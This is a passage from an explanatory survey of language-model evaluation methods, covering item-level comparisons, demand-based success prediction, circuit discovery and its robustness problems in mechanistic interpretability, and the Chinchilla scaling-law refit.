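The o1 tests did not include counting, and later work bears on the question less directly. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a 2026 paper on counting in long texts, models accuracy as a function of the true count N. For models that answer without thinking, it assumes an estimate of the total with noise proportional to N. For models that think first, it assumes N separate steps, each with a small chance of failure γ, so that accuracy is proportional to (1 − γ)ᴺ. If γ is 1% and nothing else goes wrong, accuracy is 74.7% for 29 items and 74.0% for 30. Neither formula accounts for how common a number is, so both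 predict a smooth decline, with 29 slightly easier than 30. If a reasoning model still had GPT-4's bias towards round numbers, its accuracy would depart from this curve at those numbers, so the question is easy to test.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. The strings contain no evidence for any answer, so a model without preferences would give all 26 shifts the same probability. The method estimates a model's preferences roughly by averaging its log-probabilities over many strings. Each model had clear preferences, which differed between models. This supports the idea that a model leans towards some answers before it has any evidence, but these models are small and the result does not extend to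 large reasoning systems.

The 97% and 17% figures are therefore best read as a historical result about GPT-4. The first reasoning model still showed the same tendency, though its overall accuracy was much higher. It is not yet known whether the tendency still affects counting in current models.

### Comparing two models item by item

Single answers also improve comparisons between models. In the earlier example, one model scored 80% on 500 items and another 83%, and the gap was only about 1.2 times its standard error when the results were treated as independent. With the individual answers, an analyst can ignore every item that both models got right or both got wrong, because these contribute nothing to the gap. Only the disagreements matter. If the second model alone is right on b items and the first alone on c items, the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error, if the models are really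 equally good, is

SE = √(b + c)/n.

The same two scores are compatible with very different patterns of answers:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 395 | 335 |
| Only the 83% model right | 20 | 80 |
| Only the 80% model right | 5 | 65 |
| Both models wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.0 point | 2.4 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 3.0 | 1.2 |

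If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. With 25 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then occur about 0.4% of the time. With 145, a split at least as uneven as 80 to 65 would occur about 25% of the time. Only the 20 to 5 split is good evidence that the second model is better. Models whose errors were independent would disagree on about 151 items, so the right-hand column, with 145 disagreements, is close to the independent case.

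The left-hand column of the table also includes five items that only the 80% model got right. These may be accidents rather than signs of a weakness in the better model. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly and another has a 95% chance. The second is better on every item, but in a single run the first will be right and the second wrong on about 500 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 22 items.

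It takes repeated runs to tell whether a larger model is really worse than a smaller one on a given item or only did worse by chance. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues tested this for BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words. They trained many copies of each size from different random seeds and measured how often each size got each item right. After allowing for the differences that seed noise alone would produce, they found that the largest model was still worse than a much smaller one on at least 1–4% of items across three datasets, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher. They also found that the noise from fine-tuning grew with model size, which makes a single run of a large model weak evidence for claims about particular items.

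When some items get harder for larger models, controlled variants can help to explain why. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences, one possible and one impossible, that differed in a single word. For example, an explorer could give a car a parking ticket, though it would be odd. A brake could not, even though the word "brake" is more closely related to cars. When only the impossible sentence contained the related word, every model tested gave the possible sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs or fewer, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

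This suggests that the models rely partly on how well a word fits the topic, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. Each comparison used 154 English pairs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and small differences between model sizes mean little. The models were base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The test measures what they predict in running text, so we can't tell from it whether they would have answered correctly if asked directly whether a brake can issue a ticket.

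### Predicting success from an item's demands

Frequency and relatedness each explain errors on a narrow set of items. A more ambitious approach rates every item on the same general scales and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this with a method called ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026).

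The method starts with rubrics that define levels of demand. Some cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, some cover areas of knowledge, and others cover features that affect success for other reasons, such as an item's length or how easily someone could guess the answer. GPT-4o assigns each item a level on every scale, and the researchers compare its ratings with those of people. They then use a model's graded answers to the rated items to fit a predictor, called an assessor, that turns the levels into a probability of success. For a new item, the assessor needs only the ratings.

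A simple assessor with one scale might use the formula

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

where d is the item's demand, a is the model's ability, and s determines how steeply success falls as demand rises. If a is 3.5 and s is 1.5, the model has a 90% chance on an item with a demand of 2 and a 10% chance on one with a demand of 5. Psychologists use similar curves in item response theory, but they estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of many test takers. ADeLe takes it from the item's content, so one model's results are enough to build that model's profile.

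This is an advantage over methods that extract abilities from a table of benchmark scores. Those methods need many models, and researchers have to decide afterwards what each extracted ability means. Zhou and colleagues point out that different groups have found different numbers of abilities in such tables, three in one case and a single general factor in another. Fixing the scales in advance avoids that problem, but the results then depend on the choice of scales. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such taxonomy reflects the culture it comes from.

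The 2025 preprint applied 18 rubrics to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Assessors that used the demand levels predicted success on individual items better than fine-tuned language models or predictors built from numerical representations of the text. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks the assessor had not been fitted on. These are a harder test, because a predictor that has only learned which benchmark an item comes from will still do well on familiar benchmarks.

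Even a good assessor can miss a behaviour that its scales don't describe. Counting 29 letters and counting 30 letters would probably receive the same ratings, and so the same predicted chance of success. For GPT-4, the best single prediction on an even mix of the two is 57%, which is 40 points too high for every list of 29 and 40 points too low for every list of 30. A calibration check would miss these errors because 57% of the answers would be correct overall, but testing a controlled variant that changes only the length of the list would reveal them.

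### Competence, performance and mechanism

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, arguing that a model may fail because of the question's wording or the evaluation method rather than because it lacks the ability.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers with several prompts. With ordinary English words and a shift of 9, it gave exactly the right text 34% of the time when it could answer freely, and 4% of the time when told to output only the text. Another prompt asked it to write a table of letter substitutions before answering. Almost all its tables were in a valid format, and the substitutions in them were correct, but its final answers at a shift of 9 were right only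 2% of the time. GPT-4o could therefore work out the code but, with that prompt, could not reliably apply it. A benchmark score based only on the final text would not show which of these steps had failed.

For this reason, McCoy and colleagues claim only that one kind of input is harder for a model than another, not that the model is incapable of handling either. Such a comparison remains valid even with a poor prompt, as long as both kinds of input get the same one. When they asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but common shifts and probable sentences were still easier.

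However, a model can respond to the same prompt format in different ways. Musawi and Lu found that GPT-4o decoded 80% of ordinary-word texts correctly at a shift of 6 but encoded none correctly. The prompt format was the same for both tasks, but the model wrote out every letter substitution when decoding and gave only the final answer when encoding. Either the direction of the task, which the comparison was meant to vary, or the difference in shown working could account for much of the gap.

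Correct answers need the same scrutiny as errors. SNLI, a benchmark that Holtzman and colleagues discuss, tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers later found that systems could do well on it when given only the second sentence, so correct answers on SNLI are weak evidence that a system can compare two sentences.

Careful variants do not establish how a model arrives at its answers, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o decoded every text made of ordinary words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the encoded forms of common words, but a preference for probable outputs would produce the same gap. At a shift of 9, the model decoded 68% of the ordinary-word texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. Text encoded with that shift is rare online, so memorisation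 is a less likely explanation for the second gap, but the model may rely on both memorisation and a preference for probable outputs to different degrees.

McCoy and colleagues consider two possible sources of o1's preference for probable answers. It could arise as the model generates each word, as it does in other language models, or when the model chooses between several lines of reasoning and favours the one that ends in a more plausible answer. Both would lower accuracy on improbable text, and OpenAI disclosed the length of o1's chain of thought but not its contents, so outside researchers could not tell the two apart from o1's behaviour.

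## Components: finding the internal parts behind an answer

When two mechanisms would produce the same answers, researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. This is the work of mechanistic interpretability, which usually produces a circuit, a set of components that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. To find a circuit, researchers choose a narrow behaviour and a way to measure it, then make many small changes to the network's activity.

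### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The search starts with a behaviour and a pair of prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The altered sentences have the same structure but three unrelated names, so they have no right answer. The method swaps a component's activity between the two prompts, so it cannot detect a component that does the same thing on both. For example, both sentences call for a name, so swapping the activity of a component that only signals that a name comes next changes nothing.

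The next choice is an output measure. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. A common measure is the logit difference,

m = logit(Mary) − logit(John),

which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At m = 3, "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John".

The researcher then applies activation patching to one component at a time, giving it on the original prompt the activity it had on the altered one. The normalised effect of the patch is

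E = (m original − m patched)/(m original − m altered).

If m is 3 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered one and 2.1 after the patch, E is 0.3, so this component accounts for 30% of the difference between the prompts. A negative E means the component worked against the right answer. Ablation instead replaces the component's activity with zero or with its average over many prompts.

Patching everything separately is slow. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. At two runs per connection and prompt, 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a linear approximation:

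m patched − m original ≈ (a altered − a original) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the component's activity and the derivative is taken on the original prompt. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component.

The approximation fails when the response is not linear. Suppose m rises by 4 as a goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If a is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers m by 4. But the derivative at a = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivative at several points between the two prompts. Here the average is 2, and multiplying it by the change in a, −2, gives the correct effect of −4.

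Finally, the researcher ranks the components by effect, keeps those above some cutoff and ablates all the others. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

f = (m circuit − m empty)/(m model − m empty),

where "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model has m = 3.5, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, then f is 0.8. The test should use inputs that played no part in the selection.

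An ablation experiment needs a control, because removing any few heads from an important layer might reduce accuracy. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Ablating four selected heads cut the model's accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four random heads from the same layer left it unchanged.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

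The sentences about Mary and John come from a task called indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and their circuit is still the standard example. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases.

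However, the right name had an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the model on the task. A circuit that explains the logit difference accounts for the choice between two names, but it may leave out whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's activity only along its direct route to a chosen destination and keeps the other heads as they were. Three heads in the later layers had a large positive effect on the output. The researchers called them name movers because they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a name mover's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for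 an average head.

Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John". These four depend on heads that detect that "John" has already occurred, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Together, all these heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Other heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

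The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which is 18% of the model's heads. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the combinations of head and position. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, using F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit.

Faithfulness compares F(M) with F(C). The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the effect.

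Completeness asks whether anything is missing. If a model has two separate parts that can each do the whole job, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. The omission shows when the researcher removes that part from both the circuit and the model, since the circuit then fails and the model carries on. For any set of heads K, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should therefore be small. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit failed this version of the test.

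The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing the head along with K gave a noticeably different result from removing K alone. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The circuit also led to a prediction about behaviour. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John, which lengthened the text equally, produced errors only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. But the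 prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence for the proposed procedure than a high faithfulness score alone.

### What is readable and what the model uses

Researchers can also study activity without changing it. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the model's activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. If the probe works on new sentences, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably read sentence length from GPT-2 small's activity at the last word, because the model's input includes the position of every token. The model's choice between Mary and John does not depend on that length. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the part of the activity that the probe reads and check whether the model's output changes.

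Single MLP units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers try to find better units, called sparse features. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a direction after the inputs that activate it. The name is based on a correlation, so they need to test it causally, as they would a probe.

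Mueller and colleagues compared ways of isolating the variables that a model uses in a task, and found that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activity vector. The best method was distributed alignment search, which starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and looks for directions in which swapping activity between two inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it is given a variable to look for and the autoencoder is not. A list of features may still be the more useful starting point for someone who has no hypothesis yet.

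An attribution graph connects such features for a single prompt. Researchers replace the MLPs with sparse approximations called transcoders and estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model and must be tested by intervening on that model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes such a test by the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 MLP units that it had found with an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random units from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

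This is causal evidence that the group matters. It doesn't establish that all 18 units were necessary, that no other group could play the same role, or that the units carry information about the film. Yavuz examined these questions in smaller models, and they have also been a major focus of research on circuits since 2022.

### Self-repair

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name movers".

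The two experiments give different results because they measure different things. Path patching holds the other heads fixed to isolate a name mover's direct contribution. Knocking out the name mover lets later heads respond to its absence, so the result also includes any compensation from them. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, produced the backups. They had not tested this explanation or whether other tasks show the same compensation. Yavuz cites later work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who described a "Hydra effect" in which later layers compensate for ablated ones.

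A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in normal operation. The completeness test can reveal the problem, but only if someone tries the right set of heads. The 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

### What replaces the removed activity

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher removes everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to put in their place, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

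Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. The original 87% score came from ablating heads at specific positions by replacing their activity with averages. When they ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used activity from a single altered prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position instead of specific ones.

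A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave much higher scores. Those percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands.

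Wu and colleagues reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless, because a percentage becomes enormous when the full model's effect on a prompt is close to zero, even if the circuit is only slightly off. This explains the outliers well, but it explains the ordinary spread less well, since scores for the middle half of the prompts also varied widely. A circuit that is right on average can still explain individual answers poorly.

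Some of the disagreement over ablation disappears once researchers say exactly what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with activity from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys the position signal. Three automatic search methods used replacement from other inputs, but the answer key assumed zero ablation, so the methods appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. With a matching answer key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

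One suggestion for GPT-2 is to use zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice between names.

Yavuz found a case where this choice changes the conclusion completely. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and Yavuz selected the 12 MLP units whose removal did the most harm. Setting them to zero reduced the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. The selected units also mattered for ten new questions. By the usual standards, these results would support the claim that the units help the model recall capitals.

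Yet when Yavuz replaced the activity of the 12 units with their activity on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activity was nearly constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relies on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about Paris or any other city. A control with random units could not reveal this, because it only shows that the chosen units differ from random ones in some way. Swapping in activity from other questions tests whether the units carry information specific to each question.

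### Several circuits for the same behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria pick out only one circuit for a task, as researchers often imply when they speak of "the" circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

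The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone, and the activity of each fitted an average of 535.8 interpretations as a sequence of logical operations. Most of these interpretations contradict each other about what the network computes or where. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not settle the matter, because no single one was the simplest.

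It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Larger toy networks had more valid explanations, which suggests that the problem gets worse with size. But networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer, at least up to four operations, and a language model uses the same weights for far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models.

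Yavuz's second experiment gives some evidence from real models. It used two-step questions, like the riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and set their activity to what it was when the model processed the first step alone. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random units never did.

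Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight units, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model's initial confidence was low, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. Activity from an unrelated question also lowered the logit difference considerably, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer. The experiment shows that more than one set of units can be sufficient to change an answer, but not that the model runs two complete and separate circuits.

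One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. For an engineer who wants to change a particular answer, any group of units that reliably does so may be enough. The response is less convincing when the goal is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because two circuits that give the same output on every tested sentence can differ on the next one. It is then useful to find an input on which they differ and run the model on it.

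### New samples, new wording and new settings

A circuit also depends on which prompts were sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate, subject to error. A component's importance is an average over prompts, but in GPT-2 small its effect varied widely from one prompt to another, even when they calculated it exactly rather than with the linear approximation.

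The cutoff then turns small errors into large differences. Suppose a circuit has room for 100 connections. Sixty are clearly important, and the other 40 places are filled from 80 connections with nearly equal scores. If the choice among those 80 is random, two samples will on average produce circuits that share 80 connections out of the 120 that appear in either, an overlap of 67%. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on many resampled datasets and reporting how stable the result is. They used 100 resamples in their tests.

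Mahale also varied the analyst's settings, because the European Union's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, and such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would write contradictory ones. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, all taken from published software, into 15,840 ways of searching for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The most common conclusion (41%) was that the behaviour depends on a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

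The 4% exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits differ greatly in size. A third of them have just 10 connections. If such a circuit lies entirely inside one with 1,000 connections, their overlap is still only 1%. A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and checks only whether they point to early, middle or late layers. By that measure, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches do find something, but on this task they are not much more consistent than chance about even which part of the network is involved. Mahale tested only one model and one task.

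Some of this instability comes from the methods, and better methods reduce it. Wu and colleagues changed integrated gradients so that the derivative at each point between two prompts is weighted in proportion to how much the activity changes there. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's and were about as faithful.

Wu and colleagues trace another part of the instability to the models themselves. They studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and calculated a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentences fell into two groups according to their wording. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over both groups would describe a circuit that the model may never use. If this is typical, the circuit of Wang and colleagues is best understood as an account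 of their 15 sentence templates rather than of indirect objects in general.

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers used to test each new method in their own way. They fixed the tasks, the altered prompts and the measures, and kept a private test set that includes names absent from the public data. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area under the resulting curve so that the score doesn't depend on one cutoff. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against a correct answer.

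Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best on MIB. In a competition on the same benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. These results suggest that some search methods are better than others and that accounting for stability helps. They don't resolve the problem of non-uniqueness, because two different circuits can both score highly on MIB.

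### Which models researchers can study

All of these methods require access to a model's weights, because the researcher has to record and overwrite activity inside the model as it runs. A company that offers a model only through an online service typically returns text and perhaps some probabilities, so outsiders work on models whose weights are public. MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billion parameters. The largest model in the studies described here is Qwen3-32B, which Goodfire studied.

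The model must also be able to do the task, and GPT-2 small, the most thoroughly studied model, can do very little. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, it answered 3% of grade-school science questions correctly, while Llama-3.1 8B answered 93% correctly on the easier set and 79% on the harder one. Much of the evidence about circuits therefore comes from a model too weak for most of the benchmarks people care about.

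Some laboratories have published studies of their own closed models. Anthropic released a study of sparse features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and OpenAI published work on sparse features in GPT-4. Outsiders can't repeat the interventions, try another kind of ablation or search for an alternative circuit in the same model.

Outsiders studying a closed model have to extrapolate from open ones, and some kinds of findings carry over better than others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes several kinds of claims, including claims about what a component does and claims about where it is. Xu trained the small model six times from different random seeds. All six copies learned to recall the code word, but each used different heads, so a list of head numbers from one copy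 would be useless for another. A claim that some small group of heads attends back to the code word is more likely to hold in another model, but confirming it still requires access to that model's weights.

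## Scaling laws: regularities across many models

Scaling research treats each model as one data point and looks for a formula that fits the points. Some researchers train a model ladder, a series of models that share a recipe but differ in size and amount of training text. This isolates the effect of scale within that recipe. Others collect scores for existing public models, usually from many developers. These models cover many recipes, but a large one usually differs from a small one in data, architecture or tuning as well as scale.

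### A loss law for one recipe

The standard formula for a ladder comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text. It is above zero because many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.348, each doubling of the parameters reduces A/N^α by 21%, however large the model already is.

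Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula then gives

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats per token.

Suppose the developer now has 16 times as much compute. Using all of it to train a larger model on the same 20 billion tokens allows 16 billion parameters, and the predicted loss falls to 2.31. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens takes the same compute and gives a predicted loss of 2.25. The data term for the 16-billion-parameter model stays at 0.356, because increasing model size cannot reduce it.

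Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a fixed budget C fixes the product of N and D. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1 − a), where a = β/(α + β).

If the two exponents are equal, a is 1/2, and size and data should grow at the same rate.

To estimate the five constants, researchers record N, D and the final loss of every run. An optimiser then adjusts the constants to reduce the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the gaps with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs have less influence. The optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 initial guesses.

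### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the refit

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models, which implied that a developer with more compute should mostly increase the model's size rather than the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes later attempts to explain the disagreement. One factor was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model.

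The Chinchilla study's own estimates were also inconsistent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways: by training models of fixed size on different amounts of text, by comparing models of different sizes at equal compute, and by fitting the loss law. The first two methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but the fitted law implied about 70.

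Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from the position and colour of the points in a published figure. This gave each loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very high losses and very little data, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
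| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |

I calculated the last row from the constants, using 1.4 trillion training tokens. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 0.05 nats, but the amounts of data they recommend differ by a factor of more than three. The recommendation depends on how the loss divides between the size term and the data term, and the original fit made the data term nearly twice as large as the size term.

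One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result too small. The printed paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Early stopping also made the results look far too certain. The paper gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but each refit stopped before the constants moved far from their starting values.

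Even in the refit, the standard error of B is more than half B's value. A higher B can largely cancel out a higher β over the range of the data. The runs therefore constrain the curve better than they constrain any single constant, and the constants shouldn't be read as separate facts about language.

### What researchers use now

The Chinchilla formula remains a common starting point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* varied the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice to scale size and data together held up well. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less general. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that a lower ratio is best with higher-quality data. The calculation also includes only the compute used in training. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model on more text, because each answer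 will then take less compute to produce.

Researchers have also questioned the form of the Chinchilla formula. It adds the size and data terms, so the predicted benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact. The two formulas had similar errors far outside the fitted range when fitted to the full set of Farseer training runs, but the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of the new one when fitted to an L-shaped subset. With a variant of the fitting procedure, the Chinchilla formula did better on the full set. Two formulas can thus fit the available runs almost equally well and still give different predictions for a much larger model.

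Scaling-law results also depend on the analyst's choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys over 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that many omit details needed to reproduce their conclusions. Refitting existing and newly trained models with different choices showed that the results can be fragile, and the survey found no procedure that guarantees a good fit. A developer therefore needs a ladder of models trained with its own recipe, and should report how the forecast changes under other reasonable fits.

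### Latent abilities in public models

Few researchers can afford to train hundreds of models. Many more can analyse a table of published scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Scores in such tables tend to rise and fall together, so researchers try to explain them with a few latent abilities. A factor model assumes that

score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + … + error.

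Each benchmark has its own loadings, which show how strongly its score depends on each ability. The error term covers everything specific to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. The method finds the loadings and abilities together, and the researchers then name each ability after the benchmarks whose scores depend on it most.

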